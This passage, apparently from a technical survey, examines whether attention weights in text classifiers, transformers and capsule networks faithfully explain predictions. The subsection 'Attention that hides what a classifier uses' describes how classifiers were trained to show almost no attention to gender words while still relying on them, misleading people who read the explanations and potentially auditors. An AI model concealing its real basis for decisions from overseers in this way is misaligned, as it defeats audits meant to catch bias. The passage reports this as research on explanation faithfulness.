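They first compared the effect of erasing the largest attention weight with the effect of erasing a randomly chosen one. Erasing the largest usually changed the output more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. We would expect this if attention measures importance. But even when the largest weight exceeded the other by 0.4, the two effects were often almost the same, and in the vast majority of texts erasing the largest weight did not change the predicted class.

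Repetition in the text explains part of this. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

To allow for repetition, they erased weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the predicted class changed. They compared the number of erasures with the number needed when they ranked positions by gradient, which measures how fast the decision changes as the attention weight changes. In ten of the 16 classifiers with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Repetition affects both rankings, so it can't easily account for this difference. Attention weights seem to be an imprecise measure of importance even for the vectors they multiply.

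The encoder again made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder and attention over all the words, Serrano and Smith had to erase a very large share of the weights before the predicted class changed. They had to erase far fewer with a convolutional encoder, which mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Even then, ranking them by attention weight multiplied by its gradient often changed the class with fewer erasures.

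### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test their second condition, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained classifiers and left everything else as it was. They measured the change in the prediction by total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If a classifier's probabilities for "negative" and "positive" change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.95 and 0.05, the TVD is half of 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.04. For the difference between two sets of attention weights, α and β, they used Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set with the average of the two:

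JSD(α, β) = ½ Σⱼ αⱼ ln(αⱼ / mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ βⱼ ln(βⱼ / mⱼ), where mⱼ = (αⱼ + βⱼ) / 2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 if they are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 if they fall on entirely different words. For example, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three words have a JSD of 0.31 from weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

Jain and Wallace first randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. The classifier gave one film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative, and much of the attention was on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed this score by a median of only 0.006. They found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling made little difference to the prediction.

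Jain and Wallace then searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but hardly change the prediction (for classification, by a TVD of at most 0.01). In the same review, they could move the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and keep the score at 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original was close to the maximum. One reason is that recurrent encoders tend to produce similar vectors at every position.

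The diabetes task was an exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the record strongly indicate the diagnosis. For patients without diabetes, they could again find very different weights that gave the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights also changed predictions on questions about CNN articles, where the classifier had to choose from many answers instead of two.

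These experiments show that the prediction for a given text often doesn't depend on the particular attention weights the network used. Jain and Wallace accepted that a prediction might have several plausible explanations, and that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that substituted attention weights are a rival explanation only if a trained network produces them, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first false. They proposed four tests and ran them on the same classification data with the same kind of recurrent network.

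The first test compares learned attention with equal weights to check whether a task needs attention at all. On AG News, learned attention reached an F1 of 0.964 and equal weights reached 0.960. On the diabetes data set, the figures were 0.775 and 0.706. Attention added so little on AG News and 20 Newsgroups that both were set aside, which removed two of the data sets Jain and Wallace had used to argue against attention.

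For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks from different random starting weights and measured how much the attention weights varied for the same text. The attention weights varied surprisingly little for short sentences from film reviews (the SST data). For records of patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less unusual. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a reason to discount the adversarial result on those records. But the variation also counts against treating attention weights as explanations. If retraining the same network gives different attention weights for the same record, a single set can hardly be the explanation of the network's prediction.

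The third test used the simpler network described earlier, which processes each word separately. In training and testing, this network had to use the attention weights of a recurrent classifier. In the fourth test, a second, adversarial recurrent network was trained to match the first classifier's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the first's.

The table shows how well the simpler network did with each set of weights, including those from the adversarial network.

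| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the original recurrent network | Weights from the adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the original network's weights were more useful than the ones the simpler network learned itself. This is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on informative words, and that attention weights are not arbitrary. On three of the tasks, the adversarial weights were much less useful. Anemia was the exception, probably because the records contain a few informative words that are hard to avoid and most of the patients belong to one class. The adversarial weights were also closer to the original ones on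 Anemia than on the other tasks.

The result for diabetes is less clear than it appears in the table. The F1 of the adversarial network that supplied the weights had fallen from 0.775 to 0.690, so the comparison may not have been fair. The IMDB comparison doesn't have this problem. The adversarial network's attention had an average JSD of 0.615 from the original, close to the maximum, yet its F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's 0.902. The simpler network still did worse with these weights than with no attention.

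Both sides can cite the IMDB result. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the original weights contained information about important words that the adversarial ones lacked. But a classifier can be accurate even if its attention is no use for finding those words, and its predictions don't reveal whether the attention is useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such networks exist and that attention was easy to change on most of their data sets. But they say Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy it was, because finding one network that produces different weights for every text is harder than searching for new weights one text at a time.

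Tutek and Šnajder repeated the fourth test and decided they could conclude little from it. Training the second network to copy the first one's predictions, including its mistakes, may push it towards using the same patterns in the text. Also, nobody had marked the relevant words in these data sets, so a large JSD could mean that the second network had found either a reasonable alternative explanation or a meaningless one.

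### Attention that hides what a classifier uses

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial network only had to produce attention weights that differed from the original's. A company that wanted to conceal a bias would need its network to keep attention off certain words while still using them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that this is possible.

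One of their classifiers labeled short biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. The researchers chose the biographies so that gender words such as "she" and "Mr" helped with the task. A recurrent classifier trained on the full text was 96.4% accurate, and 50.3% of its attention was on these words. When the researchers removed the gender information and retrained it, accuracy fell to 93.3%. They then trained a classifier on the full text to put little attention on the gender words. These words received less than 0.01% of its attention, but it was 96.7% accurate, which it could hardly have been without using them. People who saw the words highlighted for this classifier concluded that gender had played no part in its predictions.

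This works largely because of the recurrent encoder. In another task, the goal was to identify a person's gender from a biography, and the labels depended entirely on the pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues trained a classifier to give the pronouns little attention, then set their attention weights to exactly zero. The classifier still got more than 99% of the biographies right, because the encoder had already passed the pronoun information to the vectors at other positions.

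A classifier without an encoder cannot mix information from other words into a word's vector, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the pronouns' weights were zero. Its weights could still be misleading, because it was 99.2% accurate with only 0.8% of its attention on the pronouns. Training had made the pronouns' vectors much longer, which made up for their small weights. So even when vectors don't mix words, it isn't safe to interpret the weights without also looking at the vectors they multiply.

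The deception did not always succeed. In one task, each text combined a sentence from a film review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the classifier had to judge the review without appearing to attend to it. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% for the recurrent classifier, and to roughly chance for the classifier without an encoder. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these networks were too small to judge the review and hide their attention to it at the same time.

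Most developers don't train their networks to mislead anyone, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary classifiers. They matter more for audits, because the owner of a biased classifier may have a reason to hide the bias. Pruthi and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on attention weights has to know how the network was trained, but an auditor may be unable to check this.

### Repairs to recurrent classifiers

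Other researchers tried to make attention easier to interpret by changing the classifiers. Mohankumar and colleagues trained the encoder to produce vectors that were less similar to one another, and Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each vector close to the word at its position.

Besides the distance penalty described earlier, Tutek and Šnajder tried attaching each word's original vector to the encoder's output, and also training the encoder to predict hidden words from their context. They then replaced the trained attention weights with equal ones and measured how much performance fell. A larger fall means the classifier depended more on its attention weights.

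On IMDB, the ordinary classifier lost 10.0 points of F1. With the word vector attached, the loss was almost the same, at 10.2 points. The network could still ignore the extra information, as with other designs that offer a structure without enforcing its use. Predicting hidden words raised the loss to 22.8 points, and the distance penalty raised it to 56.2. The penalty therefore made the attention weights matter far more, while reducing the classifier's normal F1 only from 88.3% to 87.1%.

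The improvement may be harder to keep in networks with more layers. In a preliminary experiment, Tutek and Šnajder stacked two or three recurrent layers. Giving every word equal weight lowered the ordinary IMDB classifier's score by 10.0 points with one layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. With the distance penalty, the drop was still 51.2 points with two layers but only 7.6 with three. The results for other repairs and data sets were less consistent, and the researchers advise caution.

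A classifier can also depend heavily on weights that highlight the wrong words. A large loss shows that the weights matter, but not that each weight belongs to the word displayed with it. To check this, Tutek and Šnajder estimated how much information each of the encoder's vectors retained about its word, and found that the distance penalty roughly doubled that amount for common words on IMDB. They would still like tests on data in which people have marked the relevant words.

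Chrysostomou and Aletras gave every word in the vocabulary a score that doesn't depend on its context, and had the network multiply the word's attention weight by this score. They measured the fraction of words they had to delete to change the predicted class. With an LSTM, a common type of recurrent encoder, their simplest version reduced this fraction from 0.56 to 0.48 when they ranked the words by attention, and from 0.44 to 0.20 when they ranked them by attention multiplied by its gradient.

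The attention weights themselves therefore improved only slightly, and by another measure they got worse. Deleting only the word with the largest attention weight changed 6.2% of the LSTM classifiers' decisions before the repair and 4.8% after it. This makes sense because the repaired network weights each vector by attention times the word's score, and the attention weights leave out the score, while the gradient includes it. The repair makes better explanations possible, but a person can no longer get them just by reading the attention weights.

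### When attention weights explain a prediction

The 2021 survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* refers to a growing debate about whether attention is interpretable, and *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), which now covers papers up to 2025, still calls it a debate. For recurrent text classifiers, however, the experimental results are more consistent than the titles of the papers reporting them suggest. Attention weights are a reasonable explanation when the task needs attention and the encoder mixes little information between words.

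Researchers can use Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights network to test whether a task requires attention, but not whether a particular classifier relies on it. On 20 Newsgroups, training with equal weights lowered F1 by only 0.8 points. When Tutek and Šnajder instead equalized the attention weights of a classifier that had already learned them, its F1 fell by 9.8 points. That classifier had come to depend on attention for a task it could have learned almost as well without it. Researchers who want to explain a particular classifier's predictions should therefore also change that classifier's attention weights.

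Diabetes classification is the clearest example of a task that needs learned attention weights. They improved F1 by 0.069, and Tutek and Šnajder found that any change to a trained classifier's weights reduced its F1 to zero. Even so, the weights explain only positive predictions well. A few words can show that a patient has diabetes, so a large weight on them helps explain a positive prediction. A negative prediction probably depends on those words being missing, and attention can't put weight on missing words.

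When an encoder mixes less information between words, the attention weight on a position is more likely to reflect the word there. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests without their repair, deleting words in order of attention to change the prediction meant removing 41% of them when the encoder treated each word separately, 45% with a convolutional encoder, and 56% or 57% with the two recurrent encoders. So attention worked better with less mixing, although 41% of the words is still a long explanation.

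When there is no mixing at all, the final score is a weighted sum with one term per word (plus a constant). Each term is that word's contribution, and it explains the prediction more exactly than the attention weight does. It avoids the problem of long vectors, and it also shows whether the word counted for or against the prediction, which attention weights can't because they are never negative. Suppose a review has three words with attention weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the final layer scores them −1, 2 and 0. Their contributions are −0.5, 0.8 and 0, so the review scores 0.3 and the classifier labels it positive, even though the word with the most attention counted against that answer.

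Removing the encoder reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the task. In Serrano and Smith's classifiers with a single attention layer, removing the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 72.3% on Yahoo Answers and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon reviews. A developer who wants attention that people can read may accept a loss of about three points when sorting questions by topic. The larger loss on reviews is less surprising, since a network that processes each word separately ignores word order and can't distinguish "not good" from "good, not".

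## Whether attention can be read in transformers

Attention is easiest to read when a single layer weights vectors that each represent one word. The standard version of BERT, a transformer, instead has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one passage produces 144 grids of weights. All but the first 12 grids apply to vectors in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different words.

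Attention weights are much more useful to a researcher studying how information moves through a network than to a user who wants to know which words of the input mattered to a decision. The researcher might ask, for example, how a name in the first sentence reached the position where the network had to write it.

### Tracing the weights back to the input

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, given openings such as "the key to the cabinets". Its attention weights were almost uniform in the upper layers, although the answer depended mostly on one word. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to combine the weights of all the layers into weights on the input words.

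*Attention rollout* treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It first averages the heads in a layer. A transformer also adds the output of each attention layer to the vector that was already there, so rollout gives half the weight to that old vector. If W is the averaged grid and I is the grid in which every position gives all its weight to itself, the adjusted grid is

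A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout then multiplies the adjusted grids of successive layers. Suppose a text has two words, "not" and "good", and we want to know what the vector at "good" contains after two layers.

| Layer and position | Weight on "not" | Weight on "good" | Adjusted weight on "not" | Adjusted weight on "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
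| Layer 2, "good" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Information from the word "not" can reach the final vector by two paths, through either position in layer 1. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results, which gives 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.415 for "not" and 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.585 for "good". Someone who looked only at the second layer would see a weight of 0.1 on "not" and miss most of its contribution, which arrived in the first layer.

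*Attention flow* treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each word to the final vector. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so "not" gets 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 and "good" gets 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. The results no longer sum to 1 because each word's flow is calculated separately.

Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout and flow with occlusion on 2,000 sentences. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the top layer's own weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. With gradients, the correlations were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. Rollout and flow clearly improved on the top layer's weights, but the unprocessed weights of the first layer did almost as well as rollout, with correlations of 0.69 with occlusion and 0.53 with gradients. Nothing has been mixed yet in the first layer, so its weights still refer to words. On a second task, judging the sentiment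 of film reviews with a small version of BERT, all three measures had correlations with gradients between 0.09 and 0.14.

Rollout ignores the feedforward networks between attention layers and assumes that attention and the vector carried over from the previous layer always contribute equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore claims only that rollout describes the movement encoded in its own formula, which may differ from what happens to the network's vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same result whichever answer it is supposed to explain. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it would highlight the same regions to explain "cat" and "dog".

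In language models that write text, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow would therefore favour the first words, which are available to every later position, unless researchers correct for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and found that it performed badly. On questions about short passages, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention weights and measures the effect on the output. Flow required too much computation to test. The amount grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16.

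### Large weights on vectors that contribute little

Rollout and flow also ignore the length of the vectors, which affects each contribution as much as the weight does. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for this within each head. Before a head adds up its inputs, it transforms each input vector xⱼ with its value matrix, and an output matrix then transforms the result. If f(xⱼ) stands for both steps, the head's output at position i is

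yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure a contribution by the length ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ instead of by the weight αᵢⱼ.

The correction changed the interpretation of the well-known finding that BERT gives remarkably large weights to full stops, commas and the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same large weights in 992 extracts from Wikipedia, but the transformed vectors at these positions were short, so their contributions were generally small. For the separating marker, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. More common words generally had shorter vectors, but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight.

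Translation provides a better test because people have marked which words correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English transformers and paired each English word with the German word that contributed most when the network read the English word back in. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 25.0% when contribution was measured by vector length and 29.8% when it was measured by attention weight alone. A conventional alignment program had an error rate of 28.4%, and a stronger one had 21.0%. The result depends heavily on choosing the right layer, since the error rate averaged over all layers was 60.4% even when using vector length.

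The marker with a large weight and a short vector is an example of an *attention sink*, a token that receives much of the attention but contributes little. A plausible explanation for sinks is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when there is nothing relevant to attend to. If a head detects dates and the sentence has none, the weights can all go to a token with a very short transformed vector, so that the head adds almost nothing, as it should. An earlier study of BERT proposed this explanation and found that changing the weights on the separating marker hardly affected the predictions.

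In language models the sink is usually the first token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token in a standard model with 15 billion parameters received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. Much of that attention probably means that the heads had no information to add, although a display of the attention weights would suggest that the model was relying heavily on the beginning of the text.

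### Weights without a sign

Vector lengths and attention weights are never negative, so neither can show that a phrase such as "good service" counted against a network's negative rating of a restaurant.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanations of attention models give an input's effect the wrong sign. They removed the input with the largest weight in an explanation and checked whether the network became less confident in its answer. If the weight was positive and confidence rose, they counted a violation. They removed inputs in three different ways and averaged the results, because any one way might distort the network's output.

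Attention weights had a violation rate of 31% on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about photographs. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Weighting by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, was among the worst methods. Four standard tests of faithfulness did not detect the violations, because they average over many inputs and the error often affects only the input with the largest weight.

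An attention weight may show that the network used an input, but it doesn't show whether the input counted for or against the answer. The weight therefore doesn't give a reason for the answer, though people usually read a highlighted phrase as one. There is also less evidence about transformers than the number of experiments suggests. Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on six tasks, but the only transformers were two models that answer questions about images. Violations also became more common when they added layers to text classifiers, so deep language models could be worse.

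The need for so many corrections strengthens Bastings and Filippova's case for using saliency methods to find out which inputs mattered.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Researchers who study how information moves through a transformer take the attention mechanism apart. This is easier because each head does two separable things, with separate matrices. Its query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it copies from them. A grid of attention weights shows only the result of the QK circuit, so two heads with identical grids could have opposite effects, one making a name more likely as the next word and the other making it less likely.

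*Induction heads* are the standard example of how heads work together. They continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text: after A B … A, they predict B. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, where they work. The prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The textbook mechanism has three steps:

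1. In an earlier layer, a head at the position of "Sally" looks at the token before it and copies the information that this token was "Aunt". The vector at "Sally" now means roughly "Sally, preceded by Aunt".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Aunt" produces a query that matches tokens preceded by "Aunt". The key at "Sally" matches because of what the first head wrote there.
3. The induction head copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt", which makes "Sally" more likely as the next word.

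The large weight from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" in the grid shows where the answer came from, but not why the head attended there. That depends on the first head, whose contribution is now part of the vector at "Sally".

Ablation confirms that heads carry out this kind of copying, but it involves more heads than the three steps suggest. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave GPT-2 Small a string of letters followed by the same string without its last letter, which the model had to supply. They ranked the 144 heads by the effect of replacing each one's activity, then kept the highest-ranked heads and froze the rest. They needed 61 heads to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. A mechanism with 61 heads is not simple, and many of them probably do something more general than copying.

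### Splitting a score into features

Circuit tracing had taken the attention weights as given. Kamath and colleagues extended it to explain why the model attended to "Sally". They used sparse autoencoders to describe the vector at each position as a sum of features. An attention score before softmax is the dot product of a query and a key, so it splits exactly into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders failed to capture.

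Suppose the query side has the features "expecting a name", with strength 2, and "aunt or uncle", with strength 1. The key side at "Sally" has "a name", with strength 3, and "name of an aunt or uncle", with strength 1. If the head's matrices give the first pair an interaction of 0.5, the second pair 2, and all other pairs 0, the score is 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 5. Removing the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" would reduce the score to 3.

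Kamath and colleagues found roughly these two interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The heads that carried "Sally" forward attended both to names in general and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the important heads' calculation of where to attend, and left what the heads copied unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence because the intervention changed only the step being explained. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention fixed. Other heads apparently take over when the first ones fail, as with the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small.

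Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow, and found an explanation they had not expected. One group of heads gave more weight to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another group did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of bananas and compares it with "yellow". The same heads seemed to check simple sums.

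Explaining a position's score does not by itself explain its weight, because softmax calculates each weight from the scores at all positions. In the example above, if one other position scores 4, a score of 5 gives "Sally" a weight of 0.731, and a score of 3 gives it 0.269. To explain either weight, a researcher also has to explain the 4. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which other positions matter. In one case they could not trace the calculation back to its beginning because the autoencoders missed too much.

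### What a head does on ordinary text

A head that does one thing on a test prompt may do other things elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads across ordinary text and used it on the same model. They found that one early head, already known to be part of the mechanism that tracks line length, also linked the two parts of years (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words.

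A neuron outputs a single number, but a head outputs a vector, so it can write unrelated behaviours in different directions and keep them from interfering with one another. This helps a person reading the grid less, since a large weight there could belong to any of the three behaviours. Even a correct description of a behaviour may be incomplete. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head gave strong weight only to years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed.

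The words another head attends to can be misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head at "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. It was responding to information about Zambia that an earlier head had copied to that position, and the word itself was irrelevant. The later head gives weight to places that don't belong with the current place. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so the explanation accounts for the direction of the effect better than for its size. On 185 sentences that listed four cities in one country and one foreign city, the same head gave the foreign city the most weight 98% of the time.

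These are individual successes. Luger and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to break a whole attention layer into simple units, as transcoders do with some success for the feedforward layers in between. Some behaviours may be spread over several heads, although Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model. Others may depend on too many combinations of features for any short description to fit. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to write such descriptions as rules, each of which makes an output feature more or less likely when one feature follows another in the text.

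### Attention with an off switch

Some of these difficulties come from the standard design of attention, and two recent changes remove part of the cause. Qiu and colleagues added a gate to each head. After the head has calculated its weighted average Y, the network multiplies it by numbers between 0 and 1, which it calculates from the vector X at the current position:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, W is a learned matrix, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A head with nothing to add can set its gate near zero, so it no longer needs a sink.

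Qiu and colleagues compared over 30 variants on two models, one with 15 billion weights (about 2.5 billion active at a time) and one with 1.7 billion. In the larger model, the gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 6.026 to 5.761 in the larger model after training on 400 billion tokens, and from 6.180 to 6.130 in the smaller one after 3.5 trillion. As a control, they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could weaken a head but not switch it off. The first token's share was still 45.1%, which supports the idea that sinks serve as an off switch.

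The experiments measured performance and did not test whether people could understand the model better. Removing attention sinks eliminates a well-known source of misleading attention maps. But a large weight in a gated head may still contribute nothing if the gate is closed, so a reader also has to check the gate. A version with a single gate value per head would be easier to check, and it performed nearly as well, with a perplexity of 5.792 and 7.3% of the attention on the first token.

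### Removing most of the links

Draye and colleagues went further and removed most attention links from already trained models. For each pair of positions, their version of attention draws a 0 or a 1, with a probability that depends on the query and key, and multiplies the attention weight by it. A link with a 0 carries no information, which softmax alone cannot achieve. The remaining weights don't have to add up to 1, so this design doesn't need a sink either.

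Further training then minimises the expected number of links while keeping the prediction error, or loss, at or below a target τ:

minimise Σ E[number of links] + λ(loss − τ)

During training, λ falls when the loss is below the target, which gives priority to removing links, and rises when the loss is above it, which gives priority to accuracy.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Links left |
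|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion weights) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss, which is nearly right, though a rise of 0.04 in loss makes perplexity about 4% higher. In GPT-2 Small, positions average far fewer than one link per head, so most heads do nothing at most positions.

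The circuits became much smaller. On the copying task, nine heads instead of 61 accounted for 90% of the model's preference, and most of them showed the clean pattern of an induction head. On other tasks, such as naming the right person or choosing a number greater than an earlier one, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The change also made features easier to trace. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. Calculating all the influences for one prompt took minutes instead of hours, because a missing link has an influence of exactly zero.

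A small circuit is easier to study, but people can still misunderstand it. Draye and colleagues checked that the selected parts were enough to produce most of the behaviour, and for each model they used whichever of two replacement values gave the smaller circuit. They advise against treating the remaining links as complete explanations. They trained GPT-2 Small on sequences of only 64 tokens and OLMo-7B on 512, so it isn't clear how many links a model would need for long documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to fine-tune an existing language model as the method's main limitation. Draye and colleagues leave open whether removing links from the start of training would produce different circuits.

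The larger problem for explaining an existing model is that retraining may change how the model works. The nine heads might be the original copying mechanism without its redundant heads, or retraining might have built a new mechanism because the old one needed too many links. Similar loss before and after retraining is consistent with either possibility.

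## Whether capsules represent parts and routing builds a hierarchy

Draye and colleagues had to retrain their transformers to reduce the attention links to a number they could follow. Capsule researchers hoped that routing would leave only a few strong couplings for each image, and that these couplings would form the image's parse tree.

For this to work, each capsule has to stand for one thing. It should be long when that thing is in the image, short when it isn't, and equally long from every viewpoint. The couplings also have to reflect which parts belong to which wholes in each image. Mitterreiter and colleagues tested both conditions on 121 architectures, 81 on handwritten digits and 40 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained the digit networks on ordinary digits placed at random on a larger background, then tested them on affNIST, a set of digits with small rotations, shears,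 shifts and changes of size.

The capsule network of 2017 has a single routing step, so its parse tree can have only two levels. Mitterreiter and colleagues used up to eight, which allows a deeper hierarchy. Their main digit network has five capsule layers, with 16 capsules in each of the first four and ten in the last, one per digit. They trained ten copies of it.

### How much the routing changes from image to image

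Suppose a capsule has n possible parents. In what Mitterreiter and colleagues call perfect routing, it sends its whole output to one parent for each image and chooses every parent equally often. Its coupling with any given parent is then 1 for a fraction 1/n of the images and 0 for the rest. The average of the coupling is 1/n, and so is the average of its square, which makes the variance 1/n − 1/n² and the standard deviation

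σₙ = √((1 − 1/n) / n)

With ten parents this is √(0.9 / 10) = 0.3. For a real capsule, the researchers calculate the standard deviation sᵢ of its coupling with each parent i over all the test images and compare it with the perfect value:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ / σₙ

Perfect routing gives d = 1, and couplings that never change give d = 0. The paper describes d times n as the expected number of target capsules, counting only parents that are still in use.

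| Couplings from | Parents in use | Expected number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 14.9 | 4.50 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 7.0 | 1.72 |
| Layer 3 to layer 4 | 5.9 | 1.79 |
| Layer 4 to the digits | 10 | 3.78 |

The name of the measure is a little misleading, because a capsule that alternates evenly between two of seven parents would score 2.9, not 2. A score of 1.72 with seven parents corresponds to a capsule that chooses the same parent for nine images out of ten and another parent for the tenth. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the routing in the middle layers is almost static. They attribute the greater variation in the last step to the training labels, which act directly on the digit capsules. In a similar network for CIFAR-10, the middle layers scored only 1.37 and 1.61.

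A low score can also come from couplings that stay nearly equal for every image, because the measure doesn't distinguish always choosing the same parent capsule from choosing none. Neither would give each image its own parse tree. Defenders of capsules could reply that a fixed choice is sometimes correct. Noses belong to faces in every picture, so a nose capsule should always send its output to the face capsule. But then the differences between images have to come from which capsules are active, and the nose capsule should be inactive when there is no nose.

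### Capsules that are always active and capsules that are dead

In the main digit network, all 16 first-layer capsules were active for every image, with an average length of 0.95. If length is the probability that a part is present, the same 16 parts are almost certainly present in every digit, whether a 1 or an 8. The first-layer capsules therefore can't represent parts that some digits have and others lack.

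Mitterreiter and colleagues also checked whether a capsule keeps its length when the viewpoint changes. They compared the capsule lengths for each image with those for a transformed version of it. The lengths matched less closely as the transformation became stronger, for every layer and transformation they tested.

Part of this result doesn't count against the original capsule network, which Mitterreiter and colleagues also tested. Sabour and colleagues intended its low-level capsules to represent position by which capsule is active, so moving a digit should shorten some of them and lengthen others. That part still counts against Mitterreiter and colleagues' main network, because every capsule in it receives information from the whole image.

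In higher layers, many capsules were what the researchers call *dead*, meaning their length stayed near zero for all images. On average, 7% of the capsules in the second layer were dead, 56% in the third and 63% in the fourth. The researchers mention a maximum of 84% in other networks, but their appendix lists a digit network in which 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer (91%) were dead.

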